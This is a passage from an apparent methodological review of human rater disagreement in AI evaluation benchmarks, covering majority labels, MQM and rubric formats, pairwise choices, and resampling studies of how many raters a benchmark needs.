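The percentages of full agreement are not directly comparable, because full agreement becomes less likely with each extra rater. Suppose there are two possible labels and each rater independently gives an item's usual label 80% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 68% of items, three on 52% and five on 33%.

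### What the disagreements are about

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements about chatbot answers by cause. The researchers read 100 random examples from each of two datasets in which raters had chosen between answers, and three of them then coded 50 more from each to check the categories. Some raters disagreed about how an answer should be laid out. Others disagreed because the choice depended on taste, or because the answers suited users with different backgrounds and goals. Raters also often disagreed about whether a model should decline a request and about which of two refusals was better.

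Some disagreements reflect preferences, such as for bulleted lists, rather than mistakes, but sorting disagreements by subject cannot rule out carelessness. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested for carelessness by hiding 450 comments with clear answers among the others, and their nine raters each labelled between 95.3% and 100% of these correctly. The researchers also repeated 96 comments from earlier batches, a check that Haldar and Hockenmaier had not found in existing benchmarks. Raters repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.53 between different raters.

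The raters in that dataset therefore seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, and most of their disagreement is probably not due to careless mistakes. Within the Moroccan group, one rater labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. The clear-cut test comments could not reveal this difference, because raters with different thresholds will all label an obvious insult correctly.

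These raters may be unusually consistent, since the researchers chose them after three pilot rounds. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, cites research in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Specialists don't necessarily agree on the hard cases either. For two of their tasks, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who specialised in the subject. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts per task that 13 language models labelled most consistently, and 60% of the time on the ten that the models labelled least consistently. The researchers' own agreement rates were the same as the specialists' in both groups. With only 20 texts per task these figures are rough, but they are no evidence that the specialists found the disputed texts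 easier than the researchers did.

### Longer texts and disagreement

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether length, rare words, hedging, ambiguous pronouns, negation or errors such as misspellings predict disagreement, comparing texts within the same task. Only length had a statistically significant association with disagreement among the three human raters, who disagreed more on longer texts. Language models also disagreed more on longer texts, but this could have been due to chance.

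This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers estimated twelve associations, six for people and six for models, so one significant result could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 165 crowd workers, agreement with the researchers fell by about one percentage point for every 100 words of text, but the confidence interval just included zero.

The study does not identify a mechanism. Long texts may tire readers, or they may contain more conflicting evidence. For example, a speech with one emotional sentence and forty dry ones is harder to classify than either kind of sentence alone.

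If labels on long items are generally noisier, a judge model would appear worse at rating long answers even if it rated them just as accurately as short ones. This problem is different from a shared preference for long answers.

### What a majority label hides

Many datasets combine the raters' labels into one, usually by majority vote. A comment that two of three raters call sexist then counts the same as one that all three call sexist, and a model that agrees with the dissenting rater is marked wrong.

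Bazaid and Zubiaga tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and two smaller Arabic models they had trained on the majority labels. Each model was wrong on 30–45% of the contested comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. Contested comments may well be harder to judge, but their labels are also less reliable.

Suppose 60% of a dialect's speakers would call a comment sexist, and three speakers chosen at random judge it. The chance of a 2–1 vote for "sexist" is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance of a 2–1 vote for "not sexist" is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288. The chance that a split vote goes against the view of most speakers is therefore 0.288 / (0.432 + 0.288), or 40%. A model that always gave the view of most speakers would be marked wrong on 40% of such comments, so an error rate of 30–45% on contested comments is weak evidence that a model judged them badly.

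Scoring a model against the majority label also hides which raters it resembles. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a Macro-F1 of 0.80 and AraBERT, one of the Arabic models, had 0.77, but 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, compared with 42–58% for the Arabic models. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83–85% of the time with the two raters who called more than half of them sexist, but only 73% with the rater who called 35% sexist. If two raters on the panel, rather than one, had called comments sexist that rarely, GPT-5.6 Terra's score would probably have been lower.

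Individual labels can also show that an error is real. The researchers coded 89 false alarms that GPT-5.6 Terra made and the Arabic models did not. Of these, 35 were comments that prescribed modest dress or behaviour for women on religious grounds. All three raters had called 23 of those 35 "not sexist", so a split among the raters can't explain those 23 errors.

### What happens when a benchmark drops contested items

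A benchmark's developers can keep only the items on which raters agree, instead of taking a majority vote. This can raise a judge model's apparent accuracy, as Subasic and colleagues' results show. They grouped items by how many of the five raters had given the most common score, and measured how often a judge model matched that score.

| Raters who gave the most common score | Judge using a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
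|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

About a quarter of the items are unanimous, so the judge using the 1–5 scale would score between 0.4 and 0.5 on the whole set. The same judge scores 0.63 on the unanimous items alone. Part of the increase comes from those items being easier, and part from their labels being more reliable, because another panel could easily overturn a score that only two of five raters gave. The table doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

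Dropping contested items can also change which method looks best. Subasic and colleagues trained several statistical models to predict the human scores from simpler measures, such as how many words two turns have in common. Over all items, the predictions of a linear regression had a correlation of 0.47 with the content scores, compared with 0.35 for a support vector machine. On the unanimous items, the support vector machine did better, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.77 for the regression.

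A benchmark without contested items also covers less. According to *Diverging Preferences*, the original 10,000-example release of HelpSteer2, Nvidia's set of rated chatbot answers, leaves out samples with high disagreement. If raters disagree especially about refusals, layout and matters of taste, this filter removes many of the examples that could test how a model handles them. If they also disagree more about long texts, it removes long answers more often than short ones. A high score on the remaining items then shows that a model does well on clear cases, which may not be typical of what users ask.

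Removing raters can have a similar effect. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets, found three whose creators had excluded raters for being inconsistent with the other raters. This removes careless raters but also careful ones with unusual views, and it raises measured agreement in both cases. Hidden items with clear answers are a safer test of care because a rater can pass them and still disagree with the others on difficult items.

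### Keep the disagreement or resolve it?

The argument-quality review takes a *perspectivist* approach, which treats disagreement on subjective questions as information to preserve. It argues that several assessments of an argument can be valid, so a single label erases legitimate minority views. It calls for datasets to publish each rater's labels and describe the raters. Only 24 of the 103 datasets reviewed include individual labels, and 45 give no information about the raters' characteristics.

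Piot and colleagues object to kappa for a similar reason. They argue that it treats every disagreement as an error, even when raters have different but reasonable ideas of what counts as hate speech. Xu and Jurgens add that a majority vote can be wrong even when there is a right answer, because raters who know the subject may be outnumbered.

Others see low agreement mainly as a sign of a badly specified task. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The models' scores fell outside the confidence interval for human performance on 14 of 26 combinations of task and language, often where human agreement was low. On an emotion classification task, two raters had a kappa of 0.39, and people matched the answer key 45.8% of the time. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that some "superhuman"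 scores come from models reproducing quirks in the labels, and they recommend clearer tasks and guidelines. Their human scores are rough because each task had only one or two raters and at most 50 items.

Nakamura and colleagues tested clearer instructions for identifying texts about an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote sharper definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they relabelled the same texts, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. This means disagreement fell by about half, from 73% of the level expected by chance to 36%.

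The three raters had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, which may account for some of the gain. The crowd workers had neither advantage, because each saw only one version of the instructions. With the new version, two workers were 13 percentage points less likely to disagree about a text, but their agreement with the researchers who wrote the instructions did not clearly increase.

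Clearer rules can also increase agreement while making the labels less valid. Nakamura and colleagues warn against forcing every unclear text into one category. A rule that counted all doubtful cases as "no" would be easy to follow, but the labels might no longer measure the concept. If raters were labelling sexism, a rule that religious advice about dress is never sexist would settle many disputes by requiring everyone to use one side's answer.

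*Adjudication*, in which raters discuss disputed items or a senior rater decides them, may also lead the people involved to develop shared rules that never reach the written instructions. A model given only those instructions is then held to a standard it was not given. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussion among raters for this reason. The remedy is to write each decision into the instructions and have new people apply the revised instructions.

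Keeping every label also has drawbacks. Xu and Jurgens, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, acknowledge that disagreement can mix real differences of view with confusion and fatigue. Preserving it requires more labels and more computation, and someone still has to decide whose views count. The benefits for models have been modest so far. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained the Arabic models on the share of raters who chose each label, Macro-F1 barely changed. The predictions mostly moved closer to the raters on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones. None of the models could reliably identify the contested comments.

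The two approaches are more compatible than the debate suggests. If a benchmark has a definite target, such as whether a reply includes a required warning, its developers should first fix any unclear instructions. If the target is people's own judgement, as with offensiveness, clearer wording can remove misunderstandings but should not decide the question for the raters. In both cases, the published data should include the disagreement that remains after the revision.

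Rater disagreement can also appear in the score. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a result twice, counting the ambiguous items one way and then the other. Suppose raters clearly pass 60 of a model's 100 answers, clearly fail 25 and are divided on 15. The pass rate is then between 60% and 75%. A majority vote would give a single number within that range without showing how much of it depended on narrow votes.

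### When raters agree for a bad reason

Repeated labelling measures how consistently people answer, whatever their reasons. UPHELD's instructions made length one of those reasons. Raters had to give a model's turn a content score of at most 3 out of 5 if it was wordier or more detailed than the writer's, even if it was relevant and contained all the same information. They could also call a turn unreasonable for being too wordy.

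These rules may suit a benchmark of natural conversation, where brevity is part of the goal, but they mean that five matching content scores may not reflect agreement about content. Raters scored GPT-3.5 higher than the newer GPT-4o. Subasic and colleagues examined 60 turns on which the scores differed and found that GPT-4o tended to be wordier and less engaging. The agreement figures cannot show how much of the gap in scores came from the length rule.

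Raters with similar backgrounds may also share habits that did not come from their instructions. For instance, all of El Assadi and colleagues' raters were men aged 20–35 with experience in language technology.

The same doubt applies to agreement between people and models. In the seven more reliable tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied, the models matched a human rater 89% of the time when the other two humans agreed, and 66% of the time when they did not. The researchers conclude that people and models struggle with the same ambiguities, and that a human label should not automatically take precedence over a model's. But the same pattern could arise if people and models both relied on a superficial cue, such as emotional vocabulary. People would then agree more often with each other and with the models on texts where the cue was strong, even if it had little to do with the concept.

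## Experiments that compare rating scales, rubrics and pairwise choices

A rater can express the same opinion of a text as a number, a list of errors, points on a rubric or a choice between two texts. If a benchmark's ranking changes when raters use a different form, the ranking partly depends on the form. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has had people rate competing translation systems since 2006 and has changed the form of the ratings several times.

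### Scores and marked errors in machine translation

WMT's raters first used five-point scales, and from 2008 to 2016 they ranked several systems' translations against each other. In 2017 WMT made a score from 0 to 100 its official measure. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, trace that decision partly to a 2013 experiment in which raters were more consistent on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one.

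WMT standardised each rater's scores to allow for severe and lenient raters, which could change the ranking a great deal. In the 2020 Chinese–English evaluation, the raw averages of the eight machine systems that Freitag and colleagues examined all lay between 76.5 and 78.0. DeepMind's system came first on the raw averages but sixth after standardisation, while VolcTrans moved from fifth to first. It is hard to say which ranking was better, because WMT's raters scored only some of each system's documents and the selection differed between systems. Standardisation could therefore have removed real differences in quality along with differences in raters' severity.

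A professional human translation came last on both the raw and the standardised scores. Freitag and colleagues doubted these ratings, so they had professional translators reassess the 2020 material for Chinese–English and English–German using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They included ten sets of translations for each language pair, two or three of them by people.

Under MQM, the rater reads a whole document, highlights every error and gives each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor one adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse adds 25. Lower scores are better. A sentence with one serious mistranslation and two clumsy phrases therefore scores 7. Raters could mark at most five errors per segment (roughly a sentence), because long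 segments have room for more errors.

The weights given to major and minor errors affect the result. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and kept their ranking stable. One of the human translations from Chinese had more minor errors than any machine system but ranked second overall because it had so few major ones.

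The researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals give plain scores from 0 to 6. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the MQM ranking, calculated from the published ranks.

| Raters and format | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own raters, 0–100, standardised | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

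Professionals who scored translations from 0 to 6 ranked the systems almost exactly as other professionals did by marking errors. Crowd workers using the same scale produced a very different Chinese–English ranking. So the choice of raters mattered more than the rating format, at least for ranking systems. WMT's low correlations may also have other causes, such as its Chinese–English raters comparing each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

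For one of the human translations into German, the writers had deliberately paraphrased the text to move as far as possible from the usual wording. This translation came last of ten in WMT's ranking and fifth with the crowd workers, but third with both groups of professionals. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. If the raters share that preference, standardising each rater's scores cannot remove it.

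The format mattered more for individual segments, where the professionals' plain scores and the MQM scores had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5. The choice of format therefore affects a benchmark that tests a judge model on single items more than one that ranks systems by their average scores.

MQM also did not make raters equally severe. The six English–German raters gave averages between 1.69 and 2.45 error points, and the six Chinese–English raters between 3.50 and 6.27, although each had about the same number of segments from every system. These differences had little effect on the ranking because each rater assessed all ten translations of a document, so a severe rater penalised all of them.

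Freitag and colleagues used MQM as the standard for judging the other methods, so their comparison cannot independently show that MQM is right. Their best evidence for MQM is that two separate groups of professionals agreed, and that both ranked the human translations first. Ranking them first is a less useful check now that machines translate better. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations made the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

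The new labels also changed how accurate automatic metrics, programs that score translations without a human rater, appeared to be. For English–German, the same metrics' average correlation with the human scores of the systems rose from 0.54 to 0.88 when MQM replaced WMT's ratings.

### Several translations on one screen

MQM requires trained raters and a lot of their time. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a less demanding compromise. Raters mark errors without categorising them, then use the marks to guide a score from 0 to 100 (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026). In 2025 WMT used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The raters were professional translators for some pairs and linguists, students or a paid expert crowd for others. A difference in scores between language pairs could therefore reflect the rating format or the raters as well as the translations.

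WMT (2026) announced a *contrastive* form of ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text together. Its organisers also planned to judge automatic metrics by how well they predicted these scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the results paper, which has the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", so the contrastive evaluation seems to have gone ahead.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on English–Japanese translations from nine machine systems and one human translator. Professional translators marked errors and scored each translation in steps of five points, with one to four translations on the screen at a time. Some translations appeared twice to check whether raters repeated their scores. In the table, a gap is the average difference between two scores for the same translation, in points out of 100.

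| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters | Gap between one rater's repeat scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at a time, which cut rating time by 31% and somewhat increased agreement between raters, but did not make individual raters more consistent with themselves. Raters marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations, although one argument for the method is that a mistake in one translation helps raters spot mistakes in the others. The raters may have become more lenient or stopped marking trivial errors.

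Raters also gave higher scores when they saw three translations on screen instead of one. Every system's average rose, by between 1.6 and 6.5 points. The human translation gained 5.8 points and moved from fifth place to third. A score of 80 therefore means something different in each layout, even when the instructions and written descriptions of the scale are the same.

The other translations on the screen had little effect on a translation's score. Showing a stronger system's translation alongside it lowered the score by about half a point on average, and mixing the systems randomly spreads this penalty across them.

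Clearer instructions may improve agreement between raters as much as a side-by-side layout does. In a smaller trial with one translation on screen, Zouhar and colleagues compared ordinary ESA with a version that had a tutorial, fuller guidelines and a scale with fixed steps. The gap between raters fell from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4 with the modified version, although raters took slightly longer on each segment.

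### Best–worst scaling

Raters who see several items together can also judge them without scoring them. In *best–worst scaling*, a rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If a rater shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices give five of the six pairwise comparisons. A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D, so only the order of B and C remains unknown.

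An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. An item picked as best in six of ten appearances and as worst in one scores 0.5.

Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). They had people judge how positive or negative words and short phrases were, and collected the same total number of judgements for each method. Best–worst scaling gave more reliable scores.

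That result is about how repeatable the scores are, so it would hold even if raters consistently followed the wrong cue. The scores are also relative, so raters must pick a best answer from a set of four even if all four are terrible.

### Rubrics against pairwise choices in legal work

To find out which form tracks quality better, researchers need texts whose order of quality they know by some other means. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructed such an order using 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included summarising a credit agreement and drafting questions for a client interview. The research team came from Harvey, Stanford University and the data company Snorkel AI.

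Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality. The prompt set the level to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions at once, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so two lawyers rarely read the same text.

The raters were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). They received the tasks in random order and alternated between rubric scoring and pairwise choice, never doing the same task both ways. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored one answer from each level against a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On a pairwise task, the lawyer compared every pair of answers, again with one answer from each level, and chose the better of each pair. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

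| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 57% | 91% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the lawyer chose the answer from the higher level or, for rubrics, in which that answer had the higher score. Tied rubric scores count as half a win, so guessing would give 0.5. The difference of 0.127 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.067 to 0.186.

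The gap in rank correlation looks six times as large, partly because Yang and colleagues calculated the correlations after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task, which magnifies a modest advantage in single judgements. Each pair of levels had about 17 pairwise choices. If each choice is independently right with probability 0.669, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. If the probability is 0.542, the majority is right only 64% of the time.

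Having only three levels exaggerates the gap further. Without ties, the correct order gives a rank correlation of 1, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it to 0.5, and the only other possible values are −0.5 and −1. Rank correlation also ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of a win rate. The 0.669 figure is relevant to someone who plans to ask one lawyer which of two drafts is better, while 0.908 is closer to what matters for a benchmark that pools many lawyers.

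Whether pairwise choices save time depends on the number of answers. Three answers need three rubric scores or three pairwise choices, but ten answers need ten rubric scores or 45 pairwise choices. At the median speeds, the ten scores would take about 47 minutes and the 45 choices about 86 minutes. Benchmark designers can avoid the extra time by collecting choices on only some pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

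### Why the rubrics did poorly

Most of the criteria did not distinguish between answers of different intended quality. When Yang and colleagues compared human scores on individual criteria that award points, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In comparisons of "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the excellent answer got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer points 10.5% of the time. Total scores still varied widely, but little of that variation was related to intended quality.

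Penalties were not the main problem for the human raters, since removing all deductions raised the share of tasks on which "excellent" outscored "intermediate" only from 57% to 63%. For GPT-5.4, which Yang and colleagues used as a judge model on the same tasks, removing them raised the share from 37% to 83%. GPT-5.4 had given the better answers more points but also larger deductions. All eight judge models tested ranked the answers more accurately with pairwise choices than with rubrics.

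Yang and colleagues caution that the result applies to the rubrics they were given and that other rubrics might do better. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six dimensions in the prompts, and most of those matched completeness. A rubric that rarely rewards nuance or judgement will miss part of the difference between the levels, however many lawyers apply it. But rubrics can show why an answer lost, which a pairwise choice does not.

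This is consistent with the good results for error marking in translation, because an MQM rater can mark any fault in the text, whereas a lawyer with a rubric can credit only the points its authors anticipated.

The constructed order may not be the right standard. The researchers had an experienced lawyer review their approach, and also asked GPT-5.4 to compare answers from neighbouring levels. It preferred the higher-level answer 67% to 69% of the time, which indicates considerable overlap between levels. Because this check was also pairwise, it may have favoured differences that show up when answers are read side by side.

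More experienced lawyers also followed the intended order less often. The win rate in pairwise choices was about 0.74 among lawyers with up to seven years of experience and 0.56 among those with 20 years or more. These groups are small, but the difference may mean that senior lawyers had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt.

Length is another possible explanation. The higher-level answer was almost always longer, so a rater who always chose the longer text would have scored nearly perfectly on the original pairs. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, the lawyers no longer preferred the higher-level answer. The rubrics' low win rate could mean that using rubrics made lawyers pay less attention to length.

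For the same task and pair of levels, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, and two individual lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time. Two lawyers choosing independently would agree about as often if each had a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). The lawyers usually read different versions, so these figures are weak evidence about agreement on particular texts. Only three pairwise comparisons involved identical texts, which is too few to determine which method is more reliable.

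### The same items on three numeric scales

Some benchmarks need absolute scores, so their designers have to choose a range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six existing benchmarks, and sessions on the same material were about a week or more apart. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a score of 3.5 out of 5 had an exact equivalent of 7 out of 10. Six language models also rated the items.

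The table gives intraclass correlations for absolute agreement. Li and colleagues report the reliability of the average of all 12 people. The figures for a single person come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse.

| Scale | Average of 12 people | One person | Average of six models | People's average against models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
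| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The difference between the scales is clearer in one person's ratings than in the average of 12 people's, which hides most of it. Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 gives the best match between people and models and 0–10 the worst, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. Among the six women, reliability was almost the same on 0–5 and 0–10 (0.933 and 0.932), while among the six men it fell from 0.904 to 0.836. One or two raters having a bad session could cause a drop of that size.

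The best scale also varied by benchmark. People and models agreed most on 0–10 for MT-Bench and on 0–100 for STS-B, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each benchmark contributed 25 items, fewer than the 30 that Koo and Li advise for a reliability study.

Reliability depended more on the material being rated than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the calculated reliability of a single person is 0.79 for STS-B, 0.43 for MT-Bench and 0.38 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true. Pooling the six benchmarks hides this range. Pooling hid even more for the models, whose average ratings had a reliability of 0.944 across the pooled items but only 0.573 on summaries from SummEval.

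Li and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same item equivalent scores on different scales. The intraclass correlation across the three scales averaged 0.96 on moral dilemmas but 0.74 on MT-Bench. They ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, which may explain part of the inconsistency between scales.

### Severity and shared bias

If each score is the sum of quality, the rater's severity, a taste for length and random error, severity cancels in a pairwise choice:

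difference in score = difference in quality + taste × difference in length + difference in error

Raters still prefer longer texts. Clearer criteria or more expert raters may weaken this preference, but changing the format in which raters answer will not necessarily do so.

Pooling raters' choices can make the result of a shared taste look very convincing. Suppose two texts are equally good, but every rater's taste for length gives the longer one an extra half point. If the difference in error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the longer text wins 69% of the comparisons. With 17 independent raters, it wins the majority vote about 95% of the time.

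## Resampling studies of how many raters a benchmark needs

A benchmark that ranks model A above model B might rank them the other way round with different raters or items. Repeating the whole study many times would show how often this happens, but few developers can afford that. Resampling estimates the frequency from labels they already have.

### Redrawing raters and items

The usual method is the *bootstrap*. Suppose 50 raters have scored answers from models A and B to 200 questions, and A is ahead. A program picks 200 questions at random, putting each back after picking it, so some appear several times and others not at all. It picks 50 raters in the same way, then uses their scores on those questions to work out which model is ahead. After thousands of rounds, the share in which B leads shows how fragile A's lead is. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026)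 uses this two-way method, redrawing participants and scenes independently 10,000 times.

If the program redraws only the questions, every round has the same raters with the same personal leanings. Suppose three raters score a huge number of questions. On average, one puts A 0.5 points above B, another puts A 0.1 above, and the last puts A 0.3 below. A leads by 0.1 on the panel's average, and redrawing so many questions almost never changes the winner. Redrawing the raters gives 27 equally likely panels, and B leads in 10 of them.

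Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found that the results of their own benchmark depended on its raters. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Of the 28 differences between pairs of models, 19 were significant in a test that allowed only for the choice of sentences, but none was significant when the researchers treated the raters as a sample from a larger population. Removing one rater changed the winner for two of the three raters, and Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on which rater was removed.

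The models may still differ, because a test with only three raters can miss a real difference. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters with the same sentences, and that three raters could not reach it with any number of sentences. Even 27 is probably too few, because they treat the whole spread between the models' average scores as real, although the raters' differing preferences alone could have produced a spread that large.

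### Simulating labels that nobody has collected

Redrawing from three raters cannot show what 30 different people would have said. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, therefore built a simulator, which Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted to seven real datasets. It works as follows:

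1. For each of N items, draw an average and a spread for people's labels.
2. Draw K human labels from that distribution, and K labels for model A from the same one. A is therefore an ideal model.
3. Shift the item's average up or down by a random amount of at most ε, and draw K labels for model B. B is now worse than A by design.
4. Measure how much closer A is to the human labels than B.
5. Mix A's and B's labels, draw two imitation models from the mixture, and measure the same difference. Repeating this shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

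The p-value is the share of chance differences at least as large as the one between A and B, averaged over many simulated datasets. Since the researchers know A is better, a p-value above 0.05 means the dataset is too small to show it.

Homan and colleagues conclude that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 responses per item for mean absolute error, the gap between the average model label and the average human label, averaged over items.

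A rough calculation shows why. In the distribution they fitted to Toxicity, a dataset of social media comments, people's labels for one comment have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a 0–1 scale. With five labels from each side, even the ideal model misses the human average by about 0.10 through chance, which is more than the average shift of 0.05 that makes B worse when ε is 0.1. With 100 labels from each side, the chance error falls to about 0.02, and B's shift is much easier to detect.

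At that ε, the smallest sufficient number of human labels for mean absolute error ranged from 2,000 for Toxicity to 100,000 for a set of Brexit tweets labelled for hate speech. When Homan and colleagues made B worse by raising ε to 0.2, Toxicity needed 500 labels, and another hate speech dataset needed 200, with one label per item. The finding about 5 to 10 responses therefore applies to models that are close in quality. The simulated models also give K varying responses per item, unlike a judge model that gives one fixed score.

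### More items or more raters per item

Google Research turned this work into a framework for dividing a fixed budget, which Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe. The simulations varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. They were based on four sources:

- Toxicity has 107,620 comments labelled by 17,280 people.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people.
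- D3code has 4,554 items labelled for offensiveness by a pool of 4,309 people from 21 countries.
- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters answering three questions about each.

Korn and Welty report that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also say that a total of about 1,000 labels can be enough if the split between items and raters per item suits the metric. The underlying paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), shows only that a budget of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough for every dataset on at least one metric, which may not be the metric a developer needs.

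If the metric is accuracy against the majority label, more items generally help more than more raters. If 90% of people would call a comment toxic, a majority of three raters will call it toxic 97% of the time, so further labels are more useful on other comments. If the metric compares the full range of opinion, it has to distinguish a comment that 60% of people call toxic from one that 90% do. That takes more raters per item, because three raters can only give shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

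The evidence is less clear for a metric that counts the items on which model A is closer than model B to the human average. Homan and colleagues recommend more items for this metric, because a small change in either model's error rarely changes which model is closer. But with ε at 0.1, the smallest sufficient budget they found for it used 100 labels per item on six of the seven datasets.

Studies in which raters score the models' outputs directly point towards more items. In machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable rankings when raters score every document once than when they score half as many documents twice. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for repeated runs of coding agents. For a plain average over N items with K measurements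 each,

variance of the average = (variance between items) / N + (variance within items) / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the only way to reduce the variance is to increase N, which means measuring each item once.

This is compatible with Google's results because the two kinds of study use human labels differently. In a plain average of scores, random errors cancel out across items. In Google's simulations, the labels set a separate standard for each item. An error in either direction increases a model's measured distance from that standard, and adding more items does not remove the increase.

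### When the same people label many items

Homan and colleagues treat labels as independent, as if a new person gave each one, so their simulated raters have no leanings that carry over from item to item. In their simulations, redrawing labels as well as items gave smaller p-values than redrawing items alone. This need not conflict with the emoji study, because the simulations leave out the leanings that redrawing items alone would miss.

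In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) tracked which rater gave each label. All 123 DICES raters had rated all 350 conversations, so the researchers could redraw raters once for the whole dataset or separately for each conversation. They made model B worse by randomly changing 30% of its labels. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when they tracked raters and 0.019 when they did not. When they changed only 20% of B's labels and tracked raters, they could not separate the models by accuracy with any number of labels up to 50,000. Without tracking raters, 25,000 labels were enough.

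Raters for the Toxicity dataset had labelled comments in batches of 20. Resampling whole batches with their raters raised the number of labels needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These label counts are approximate because the program sometimes drew dozens of labels for a comment that only five people had rated, and repeating those five people's labels doesn't show how other people would have rated it.

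### A budget of 1,200 labels

Suppose each label records how many points better a rater finds A's answer than B's answer to the same question. A is truly 0.2 points better on average. The difference varies between questions with a variance of 1, the raters' leanings towards one model have a variance of 0.04, and all other noise has a variance of 2. If R raters share 1,200 labels equally across N questions, then

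variance of the average = 1/N + 0.04/R + 2/1200

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Plan | Standard error | Standard error if only questions are redrawn | Chance that B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
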